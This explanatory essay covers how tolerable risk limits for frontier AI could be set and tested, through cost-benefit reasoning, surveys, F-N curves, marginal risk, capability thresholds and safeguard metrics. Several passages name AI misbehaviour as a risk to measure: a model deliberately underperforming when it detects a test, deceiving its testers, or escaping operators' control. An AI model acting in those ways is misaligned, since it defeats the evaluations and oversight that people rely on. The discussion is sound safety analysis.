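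In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also uses the method to ask how much to spend on reducing the risk. US policymakers value preventing a death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely, so a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth a tenth as much.

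These calculations usually assume that a society is safe without the new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). If a dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops developing still faces its risk every year. Faster development can bring technical solutions sooner and make people rich enough to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that some technological growth usually minimises total risk, and that the best rate may well be high.

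That is a serious objection to treating a halt as free of risk, but a weaker argument for any particular AI system. The result concerns technology as a whole, and a society could grow quickly while restricting its most dangerous projects.

### Asking the public

Surveys can ask directly about risks that nobody has yet had the chance to accept or refuse. A 2025 survey of 933 Australians put numbers to the question. As Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports:

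- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

These people are far more cautious than the log-utility society in Jones's calculation. But if half refused a 1% risk, up to half may have been willing to take it, so the survey doesn't show a consensus for a very strict limit. The aviation answer is hard to turn into a number. Noetel gives the risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, but many respondents may just have been thinking of flying as very safe. Even spread over 75 years, a 0.5% risk is about 1 in 15,000 a year, well above the annual limits for large disasters in most older industries.

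American surveys have mostly asked about policies instead of probabilities. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports on a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Of these, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. These results don't establish how small a chance of failure would count as demonstrated control. Support for federal oversight also varied with the wording, from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question.

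People may hold such views without much conviction. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some respondents may not really have believed their answer, while others may have believed it but seen nothing a politician could do.

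Opinion can also change quickly. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up from 52% two years earlier. A regulator could reasonably use these surveys to reject a risk of several per cent, but they are much too imprecise to help it choose between one in a million and one in a billion, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference.

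### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between a plant that might kill one worker and a plant that might kill a whole town, so regulators also set a limit on the frequency of large accidents. They often draw this limit as an F-N curve, a graph in which N is a number of deaths and F is how often an accident kills at least that many people. Both scales usually go up in multiples of ten, so a simple limit appears as a straight line sloping downwards.

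HSE's 2001 guidance gives one point on such a graph. An accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years at a single major industrial site. To get a limit for larger accidents, somebody has to choose how steeply the line falls:

F = 1/5,000 × (50 ÷ N)ᵃ

An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if the slope is −1 (a = 1), and a hundred times rarer if the slope is −2 (a = 2).

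| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency with a slope of −1 | Highest frequency with a slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million a year | 5 in 10 trillion a year |

A slope of −1 gives each life the same weight, however many others are lost with it. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, an online forum post that collects safety limits from many fields, notes that US guidelines for dams use this slope to keep the average yearly loss of life constant. A steeper line gives extra weight to large disasters. One reason to use one is that large disasters can overwhelm hospitals and destroy the communities that would otherwise help survivors recover. But a regulator using a steeper line might spend its budget on preventing one large accident when the same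 money would save more people from small ones.

HSE chose its figure for industrial sites, where assessors can identify what might explode or leak and count the people nearby. It never meant the figure to apply to a million deaths. Extending the line that far multiplies the size of the accident by 20,000, and the choice of slope changes the resulting limit by the same factor. The figure also covers only one site. If ten AI developers each took 1 in 100 million a year as their limit, the total allowed risk would be about 1 in 10 million a year.

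Even the gentler slope gives a limit thousands of times stricter than the risks of 1% or 0.5% in the Australian survey, whatever reasonable period those risks are spread over. Anyone defending a higher limit for AI would have to argue that AI's benefits are exceptional or that the industrial approach is wrong for AI.

### Limits for human extinction

British figures give very different limits for the risk of an event that kills everybody. Extending the line with a slope of −1 to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE's "broadly acceptable" level of risk for an individual is 1 in a million a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so keeping each person's risk below that level also keeps the risk of extinction below it. This second limit is 800,000 times higher than the first, and it doesn't account for how many people die together or for the generations who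 would never be born.

*Upper bounds on tolerable risk* argues that the limit should be much stricter for extinction than for the collapse of a skyscraper, because everybody's life is at stake and there is no second chance. It adds that we face no looming threat that only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could avert. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument somewhat weakens that last claim, since a society might also need advanced AI against a threat that is serious but not certain, such as an engineered pandemic. But if the claim is even roughly right, a delay of some years would seem to sacrifice little.

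Another view is that no numerical limit on risk is appropriate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this view to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons instead of managing their risk. An equivalent for AI would be a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. Such a ban would avoid arguments about tiny probabilities, but its supporters would still have to say how sure a developer must be that a system lacks the banned ability.

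People who want a numerical limit often cite the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Some of the project's scientists had wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to an account the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. The first test took place in July 1945.

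Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, later rejected the story. He said the physicists had shown that the atmosphere could not catch fire, rather than finding a small probability that it would. A 1946 technical report partly supports him. It compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, and finds that the losses are always greater. This comparison leaves a margin for error but does not give a probability.

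The story is therefore poor evidence that anybody used such a limit. The limit is also less cautious than it may sound, because a three-in-a-million chance of killing today's eight billion people amounts to an average of 24,000 deaths for a single decision. Perhaps the better lesson from 1945 is that physicists had a theory good enough to rule out the disaster, while AI researchers have no comparable theory for a system that might escape human control.

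### Total or marginal risk

All the limits so far apply to the total risk from an activity. Many people in AI prefer marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a stated baseline. Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually better when AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks. They would use total risk where AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes its operators' control. They also advise stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from sharks.

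Railway engineers have long compared new systems with old ones. A French rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), requires a new rail system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing systems. Because the rule applies to overall safety, designers can trade one hazard for another. A driverless metro may have more accidents at the doors, where no staff are watching, if it avoids at least as much harm from drivers' mistakes.

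GAMAB resembles a marginal-risk test, but it works well for trains for reasons that often don't hold for AI. A railway has years of accident records, and passengers have in practice accepted its level of safety. A new line also tends to take over journeys from an older one, so if it is equally safe, total risk stays about the same. A new AI model often joins those already in use, and their risks can add up. Nobody has established that the risk from existing models was tolerable, either.

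An AI developer can choose between at least three baselines:

- **A world without AI.** This counts everything that AI contributes, but it becomes harder to estimate as AI spreads through ordinary work. An assessor has to imagine how well criminals would do with only search engines and textbooks.
- **The developer's own earlier models.** These are easy to test against, and the comparison shows what the new release changes. It leaves out any harm that the earlier models already made possible.
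- **Competitors' models.** This comparison reflects what an attacker could actually use instead. The result depends on how careful the other companies are.

There is sometimes a strong case for counting competitors' models. Suppose anybody can download a rival model that finds software flaws as well as the vulnerability-finding model described earlier. Withholding the vulnerability-finding model would then protect very few hospitals, because criminals would use the rival, and it would deprive the hospitals' engineers of a tool for repairing flaws.

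This argument works only if the rival model is as capable at the dangerous task, as easy to obtain and no better protected. It also matters whether the rival model will remain available. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers or add safeguards to it, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. If the rival model might soon be withdrawn, releasing a second one removes the chance of reducing the risk.

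The main argument against marginal risk is that many small additions can make a large total. Imagine that the chance of a major hospital shutdown is 2% a year without AI, and that a rule allows any release that adds no more than 1 percentage point. Each new model adds 0.9 points:

| Models released | Total risk per year | Added by the latest model | Added since the world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
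| None | 2.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 6.5% | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 11.0% | 0.9 points | 9.0 points |

If developers compare each model with the one before it, all ten pass, and the risk ends up at more than five times its starting level. If they apply the same rule but compare each model with a world without AI, the second model fails.

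Rivals can make this worse by using each other as an excuse. Suppose two companies are about to release equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully claim that its own release adds almost no risk, because the other model will be available anyway. Under a common legal test, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened "but for" the defendant's action. Neither company would meet that test, even though together they caused the harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that if assessments count the risk expected from competitors, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

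Using both measures is a sensible compromise. A developer could compare a new model with existing ones to see whether withholding it would reduce the risk, and separately check that the total risk stays under a fixed limit. If the total is already over the limit, a company whose model adds little risk may still have a reason not to hold back alone. A regulator would also have a reason to act on all the companies at once, since none of them can bring the total down by itself.

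### How developers treat competitors

Some developers have safety policies that depend partly on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

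The first condition matters most because it covers overall risk and would rule out a change that clearly increased it. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and the word "meaningfully" leaves room for the small steps in the table. The third condition is a weak protection on its own, since a company can be more careful than the most careless developer without being very careful.

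Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also takes competitors into account. Semafor reported in February 2026 that version 3 had dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. One defense is that a pause by a company without a lead might simply leave the work to a less careful developer. But the policy restrains Anthropic less as competitors catch up, and developers are most tempted to cut corners when competition is close.

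### The risk of falling behind an adversary

Governments face the same problem with higher stakes. Opponents of regulation argue that premature rules would cede strategic ground to China, according to the AI Policy Institute. On this view, a state should compare the risk of building a dangerous AI system with the risk of not having one when a hostile state does. The US armed forces objected to extra safety switches on nuclear weapons for similar reasons.

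The argument can be sound, but only if the adversary's lead would be dangerous enough. Suppose that skipping six months of safety work would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points and reduce the chance of an adversary getting ahead by 10 points. Skipping the work lowers the total risk only if the adversary's lead would itself raise the chance of an equally bad catastrophe by more than 20 points, because 10% of 20 is 2. Someone who thinks a hostile government would use its lead to start or win a major war might accept that figure, but someone who expects the lead to last a few months and change little would not.

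The answer also depends on whether the winner of the race could control what it built. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust ways of making it do what they intend. If he is right, a state gains little by building such a system first, since the system is dangerous whoever owns it. The argument about falling behind is much stronger for tools that stay under their owner's control, such as a model that finds flaws in military software.

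A state can also misjudge how its rival will respond. If the rival speeds up whenever it sees the state cut corners, the 10-point advantage shrinks and both sides carry more risk. If the rival can steal the finished model, the state's work may end up advancing the rival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which developers keep racing despite worrying about catastrophe. It cites Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him. The paper proposes coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Coordination would remove the reason for tolerating more risk only if each government could check that the others were complying. A state that held back alone would lose ground to its rivals and might be little safer.

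Even a convincing case for keeping up with an adversary doesn't justify every kind of risk. A government that needs an AI system for defence can often use it without releasing it to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a vetted group of defensive partners access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. This let defenders benefit from the model while keeping it from most people who might have misused it. An official who wants to tolerate more risk because of an adversary should therefore be able to say which capability the country needs, who has to use it, and why safer ways of providing it would be too slow.

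## How does a tolerable level become a test that an AI system can pass or fail?

Before release, a developer can't observe whether a system will keep real-world harm within the limit, so it relies on things testers can measure, such as how often a filter blocks harmful requests. To turn the limit into a performance criterion, somebody has to estimate how much harm each level of performance would lead to, then find the level that keeps the harm within the limit.

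### A worked example: ransomware

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment to restore it. The example that follows is invented, including all its figures. Criminals make 2,000 attempts a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. A developer plans to release an AI model that would help criminals attack more often and succeed more often:

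| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful attacks | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | $100 million |
| With the model, no safeguards | 2,400 | 9% | 216 | $216 million |

The model would add $116 million of losses a year. If $50 million of added loss is tolerable, safeguards must prevent the other $66 million:

share to stop = 1 − (tolerable added loss ÷ added loss without safeguards) = 1 − (50 ÷ 116) = 57%

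So the safeguards must stop at least 57% of the assisted activity, or about 78% if the developer halves the limit to $25 million as a safety margin.

The margin helps if the estimates are wrong. Suppose the true success rate with the model is 12% instead of 9%. Safeguards that stop 57% of the activity would then allow about $81 million of added loss, well over the limit, while safeguards that stop 78% would allow about $41 million.

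The calculation assumes that blocked attackers fall back to the baseline, attacking as often as before and succeeding 5% of the time. If they gave up crime instead, stopping 31% would be enough. If they switched to a rival model that gave half as much help, losses would reach $158 million even with perfect safeguards. The developer could then never meet the limit if losses were measured against a world without AI, but it would have to stop only 14% if they were measured against the rival model. The criterion therefore has to specify the baseline.

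### Should the risk estimate decide?

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use a limit like the $50 million. A company can use the limit directly in its release decisions, by estimating the added loss before each release and comparing it with the limit. Companies in other industries mostly use risk thresholds this way.

Or the company can use the limit to help set capability thresholds. It works out in advance which abilities would let an AI model push the added loss above $50 million, and which safeguards would bring the loss back down. One threshold might be the ability to break into a typical company network without expert help. Testers then only have to check whether a new model has that ability, and any model that does needs those safeguards. US nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate.

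A risk threshold is worth having somewhere in the process because it concerns the harm that society cares about, whereas a capability threshold concerns a test result. It also helps a company spend its safety budget consistently across hazards. A company that has set one in advance will find it harder to ignore a bad estimate or to argue itself into accepting more risk. And because the threshold specifies an outcome instead of a method, the company does not get locked into safety measures it chose too early.

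Koessler and colleagues also give four arguments against risk thresholds:

- They depend on risk estimates, and the risks of AI are extremely hard to estimate.
- AI is general-purpose, and the same ability can do both good and harm.
- A company that must stay under a number has an incentive to produce a low estimate.
- Somebody has to make difficult value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing risk, and how to treat uncertainty.

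Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A risk estimate can inform a release decision but should not settle it. In the ransomware example, the company would not automatically block the release at an estimate of $55 million or permit it at $45 million. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if estimates become more reliable.

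The indirect method sets a capability threshold using the same uncertain estimates that may be too unreliable to decide a release. But a company can produce these estimates months before a release, when less money depends on the answer and outsiders have time to criticise them. Two teams of testers are also more likely to agree on whether a model can break into a practice network than on how much crime it will cause. However, a capability threshold can go out of date without anyone noticing, so the company would have to redo the estimate from time to time. For example, if the number of ransomware gangs doubled, the same ability would do more damage.

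Governments sometimes use an even simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues recommend this only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, because it is a very imperfect proxy for risk.

### Pairing dangers with safeguards

A capability threshold is an incomplete test because it doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds this requirement by pairing two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, usually a model's score on a test of some ability, and a key control indicator is a measure of how well the safeguards work. For each pair, if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a certain level too.

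Fixing any two of the tolerable risk, the risk indicator and the control indicator determines the third. In the ransomware example, a limit of $50 million and an assisted success rate of 9% require safeguards that stop 57% of the activity. If the developer can stop only 40%, the model may add at most $83 million before safeguards, which means it may raise the success rate to no more than about 7.6%. Campos and colleagues expect developers to be in this position often, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks. In practice, what developers can vary is the model's capability. Campos and colleagues say a developer that can't meet the required level of safeguards must put development on hold.

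Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must protect it to "security level 3" on a published scale, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The example shows the form of a complete rule, but the rule leaves a gap. Security levels describe how hard a model is to steal, and a criminal with a paid account doesn't need to steal it, so the developer would need a second rule for misuse by customers.

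The link between 60% and 1% is the hardest part to justify, and Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to establish with current methods. They suggest asking a panel of experts, who could judge, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it added 10 percentage points to a crime group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which uses the same terms to assess companies' policies, also calls for developers to show through risk modelling why meeting the safeguard level keeps the remaining risk tolerable. A company that hasn't done this can pass its own test without knowing how much harm it is accepting.

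Campos and colleagues propose doing most of this work before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because commercial pressure grows as the release date approaches. Testing then continues during training and after release. Testers should try at least as hard as an attacker would to draw out a model's abilities, so that the result is an upper estimate.

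### Putting numbers into a risk model

The most detailed attempt to link test scores to harm so far comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine risk models, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state stealing secrets. Each multiplies the same kinds of numbers as the ransomware example:

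annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They worked out an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it, and multiplying the chances of completing each step given the one before. Modest help at each step can therefore have a large effect. If an attack has three steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. If AI raises each step's chance to 60%, that figure rises to 21.6%.

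The baseline figures came mostly from recent cybercrime data, from before criminals used AI widely. To estimate how AI changes these figures, Murray and colleagues used two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which is based on 40 real software flaws. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how many attackers there would be, and how often they would succeed, if a model could solve a given task. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence, then discussed the answers with the others and estimated again. A computer drew thousands of random values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

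The human panel covered only one ransomware scenario, because that scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues experimented with simulated experts by instructing the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in the scenario where amateurs send fraudulent emails. The estimated losses were higher still for AI able to complete every task in both tests. In some scenarios AI increased losses mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more successful or more damaging.

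In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts predicted that the tools available at the time would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the apparent reduction comes from the method, because their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's and left out some of the very large losses that raise an average.

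The comparison between human and simulated experts is the best guide to how far to trust the numbers. On the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, their probability estimates differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high. An error of that size would make the invented ransomware test useless. If the model increased the risk by $11.6 million instead of $116 million, it would need no safeguards, and if it increased the risk by $1.16 billion, the safeguards would have to stop 96% of the activity.

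Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The models are more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two experts who give different overall risks can compare their estimates step by step, which they can't do if one says only "high" and the other "moderate". Breaking the risk into steps can also show where safeguards would help most. Murray and colleagues divide an increase in risk between factors by comparing the logarithms of each factor's growth. In the ransomware example, attempts grow by a factor of 1.2 and the success rate by 1.8, so about a quarter of the increase comes from extra attempts and three quarters from the higher success rate. Limiting the number of accounts per customer would therefore probably reduce the risk less than blocking the model's most skilled assistance.

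These figures describe inherent risk, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities. A developer would still have to estimate how much its safeguards reduce that risk.

In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a broader and less precise method, adapted from the probabilistic assessments used for reactors. Jackson and colleagues explain that it begins with a system's characteristics instead of a list of familiar attacks. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They ask how each could lead to harm, including harm from incompetence, and trace the paths in both directions. They then write a report card that records their assumptions and puts each risk in a band instead of giving a single probability.

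The report card is more likely to catch a hazard that nobody had thought of, while a model like Murray and colleagues' gives more information about a hazard already on the list. A developer could sensibly use the report card to choose which scenarios to calculate in full. Jackson and colleagues find no current consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

### The 25-point threshold

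Some researchers have proposed pass marks that don't need a complete risk model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical pass marks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evidence would come mainly from uplift trials. Volunteers plan a fictitious attack, some using only the internet and others also using the AI model, and specialists score the plans. The uplift is the difference between the groups' scores.

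A model presents an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- It raises an attacker's estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the score for a plan's accuracy, completeness or a similar quality by at least 25 points out of 100.
- Where assessors compare people with experts, it closes at least half of the gap between non-experts and experts, provided that this is an increase of at least 10 points.

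Raman and colleagues wanted a line at "substantial" help, between merely detectable and severe. They took the 25 points from the AI company Anthropic, which had used a 25% absolute increase in accuracy as its "Yellow Line" for such weapons. Anthropic's "Red Line", at which a non-expert reaches expert level, roughly matches what Raman and colleagues call severe. They consider the safety margin between the two lines necessary because risk estimates are uncertain, tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and developers cannot recall a model once anyone can download it. They also did not want a lower line, since developers might then avoid running tests sensitive enough to find small effects.

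The 25-point threshold is a provisional convention borrowed from a company, and nobody derived it from a limit on harm. It can permit a very large increase in risk when the starting point is low. In another invented example, one group every ten years attempts an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and a model raises the group's chance of success from 1% to 21%. That 20-point increase passes the test, yet it adds about a 1 in 50 chance of a successful attack each year. This is 2,000 times the limit for 1,000 deaths obtained by extending HSE's figure for one industrial site with a slope of −1.

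Raman and colleagues would ideally add a stated risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood to their thresholds, but they argue for "good, not perfect" limits in the meantime. The practical case for this is strong, because a developer can run an uplift trial this year, while experts may never agree on how often terrorists will attempt an attack. A limit on the absolute increase in the chance of success can miss a large relative increase, but a rule could limit both, for example by requiring closer study of any model that more than triples a small chance.

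How assessors score the trial can decide the result. If non-experts score 20, experts score 50 and non-experts with the model score 38, the uplift is 18 points. The model passes the 25-point rule but fails the expert rule, because 38 is above 35, the halfway point to expert level. Developers should therefore choose the scale before the trial. They also have to decide how to treat statistical error. If the measured uplift is 18 points with a plausible range of 8 to 28, the model passes on the average but fails at the upper end. Raman and colleagues recommend more testing with a larger group when the range includes the threshold.

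Unlike Campos and colleagues, they think some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because in early 2025 people could bypass or remove virtually all of them. That is right for a model whose weights anyone can download, but it seems too strict for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, provided that somebody has tested the safeguards properly. Ignoring them would treat a carefully restricted service for vetted hospitals like a public release.

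All these tests also assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that could tell when it was being tested might deliberately perform badly, so Raman and colleagues also propose a threshold of 60% accuracy at telling a test from real use, where guessing would give 50%. They have less confidence in this threshold, since a model that can hide its abilities might hide this one too.

### What to require of safeguards

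Campos and colleagues favour using one number for the combined effect of all safeguards, so that a developer can decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it. In the ransomware example that number is 57%, or 78% with the safety margin. Each safeguard has its own measure, and the developer has to show how these combine to reach the total, because no laboratory test measures the total directly.

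The easiest measure to specify is the share of harmful requests that the model or its filters refuse. Campos and colleagues suggest using standard tests of resistance to misuse before release and counting successful misuses each month afterwards. But the share of requests refused differs from the share of attackers stopped, because attackers try again. If a filter catches 90% of requests and an attacker makes ten independent tries, the chance that all ten fail is about 35%. To stop 57% of such attackers, the filter would have to catch about 94.5% of requests. Attackers who learn from each failure would succeed more often, and those who need many answers in a row would succeed less often. A filter that refuses everything would score perfectly, so a developer should also report how many legitimate requests its filter blocks.

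A criterion can specify how much skilled work it must take to defeat the safeguards, measured in hours or money by testers the developer hires. The required effort depends on what attackers stand to gain. In the ransomware example, the model raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points, which is worth at most $40,000 per attempt even if the attackers gain everything the victim loses. The model would be unattractive to them if defeating the safeguards cost more than that every time. If they could defeat the safeguards once and reuse the method for 100 attempts, the cost would have to exceed $4 million. A moderate cost that attackers must pay repeatedly therefore protects much more than a high one-off cost. A developer can turn a one-off cost into a repeated one by fixing each weakness soon after finding it.

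Developers can specify which attackers the model's weights must be safe from, ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. Campos and colleagues want outside auditors to check such claims. A thief can run the model without its safeguards, so the acceptable chance of theft depends on how much harm the safeguards prevent. Suppose the safeguards stop 70% of assisted ransomware activity, leaving $35 million of added loss, and that a theft would give every attacker the model's full help for the year. To keep the expected added loss within $50 million, the annual chance of theft must be below about 19%. If the safeguards stop only 57%, the added loss reaches the limit even without a theft, so no chance of theft is acceptable. Even 19% could be too high for a regulator who cares about the worst year, when the added loss would be $116 million.

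**Time to detect and respond.** Some misuse will get past the filters, so a criterion can also limit how long the developer takes to notice an attacker and close the account. If preparing an attack takes 30 days and the model helps equally on each of them, cutting attackers off after 12 days removes 60% of the help. That would meet the 57% requirement on its own, but the developer would have to act within about six and a half days to meet the 78% requirement. A cutoff removes less of the benefit if the most valuable help comes at the start. Detection is also of little use when a single answer is dangerous, so it is a better safeguard against long cyberattacks than against the leak of a weapon design.

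A developer can't combine these percentages as if the safeguards were independent, because attackers who get past the filters will usually be more skilled and harder to spot than other attackers. The developer should therefore test the safeguards together.

These measures mainly target people who misuse a model. For models that could cause harm by themselves, Campos and colleagues call for "assurance processes", which provide positive evidence that a model is safe. One possible measure is the share of a model's internal components that researchers can explain accurately. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no assurance process that gave strong guarantees for language models, so no developer could yet pass a criterion of this type.

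### Adding up the hazards

A system can pass every test and still be too dangerous overall. Campos and colleagues address this by treating the tolerable risk as a budget. The developer divides the total among hazards, perhaps giving a larger share to cyberattacks because it wants the model to be good at programming. The risk from each hazard must then stay within its share instead of the whole limit.

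The shares can only be added up if all the risks are measured in the same unit. Murray and colleagues use dollars, which works for ransomware but is awkward for a power grid attack that kills people. An alternative is to define a level of harm, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and budget the annual chance of reaching it by any route. That still requires judging which losses are equally bad, but it avoids putting a price on every injury.

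A developer also has to reserve part of the budget for hazards that nobody has modelled. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. A developer who has studied three of the ways a model could cause a disaster shouldn't allocate the entire budget to those three.

Adding up the risks from separate hazards can still underestimate the total. Raman and colleagues warn that abilities combine, so a model with extensive knowledge of dangerous materials becomes more of a threat when it, or another model it works with, is also good at planning. Hazards can also share a safeguard, so one filter failure can expose the public to both cyberattacks and weapons advice at once. Sharing a safeguard hardly changes the average loss, but it makes a very bad year more likely. If a model can deceive its testers, the results for all the other hazards are in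 doubt. A developer should therefore treat the deception test as a condition for trusting the other results instead of giving deception a share of the risk budget.

The opposite problem arises when a system is safe in most respects but fails badly in one. Raman and colleagues would not let benefits or good results elsewhere make up for this, because in their view "intolerable risks are absolute". It is sound to fail a system for a single intolerable risk. If only the total risk counted, a developer could offset a high risk of a pandemic by making its model very unlikely to help with fraud, which would not help the people exposed to the pandemic.

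The case against a veto is that the tests are crude. A model might cross a threshold because of one badly designed trial, and the public would lose a tool that could have prevented more harm than it caused. Raman and colleagues partly allow for this. They do not want every threshold to halt development, and they see room for a more adaptive approach to cyberattacks, because software repairs are quicker than physical defences against weapons. Koessler and colleagues' warning against strict decision rules also applies, because a veto based on an unreliable estimate would also be unreliable.

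A developer can combine a limit for each hazard with a limit for the total. In this invented example, no hazard may carry more than a 0.5% annual chance of disaster after safeguards, and the total may not exceed 1%:

| System | Cyberattack | Biological weapon | Loss of control | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% | Fails on the total |
| B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.9% | Fails on biological weapons |
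| C | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | Passes |

System B has a lower total than system A, but its developer has one problem to solve and cannot offset it with lower risks elsewhere. The limits apply to the risk that remains after safeguards, so the veto rules out only a particular way of offering the system. The developer could remove the model's knowledge of biology, or offer the model only to customers who have no use for that knowledge, and then test it again.

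## What can be decided when the risk cannot be measured well?

System C passes only if its developer can distinguish a total risk of 0.8% a year from one above 1%. Nobody can currently measure the risk from an AI system that precisely. A developer is more likely to know that its safeguards have worked in every test so far. How much this proves depends on how many tests there were and who chose them.

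### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p each time somebody tries to get past it. The chance that it survives n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean attempts, testers can be 95% confident that the safeguard fails less than once in 100. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean attempts, or about 47,000 attempts if one of them fails.

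Testing can verify some useful limits. Showing that the filter on the vulnerability-finding model misses at most one attempt in 1,000 would take 3,000 trials without a miss, which a computer might run in an afternoon.

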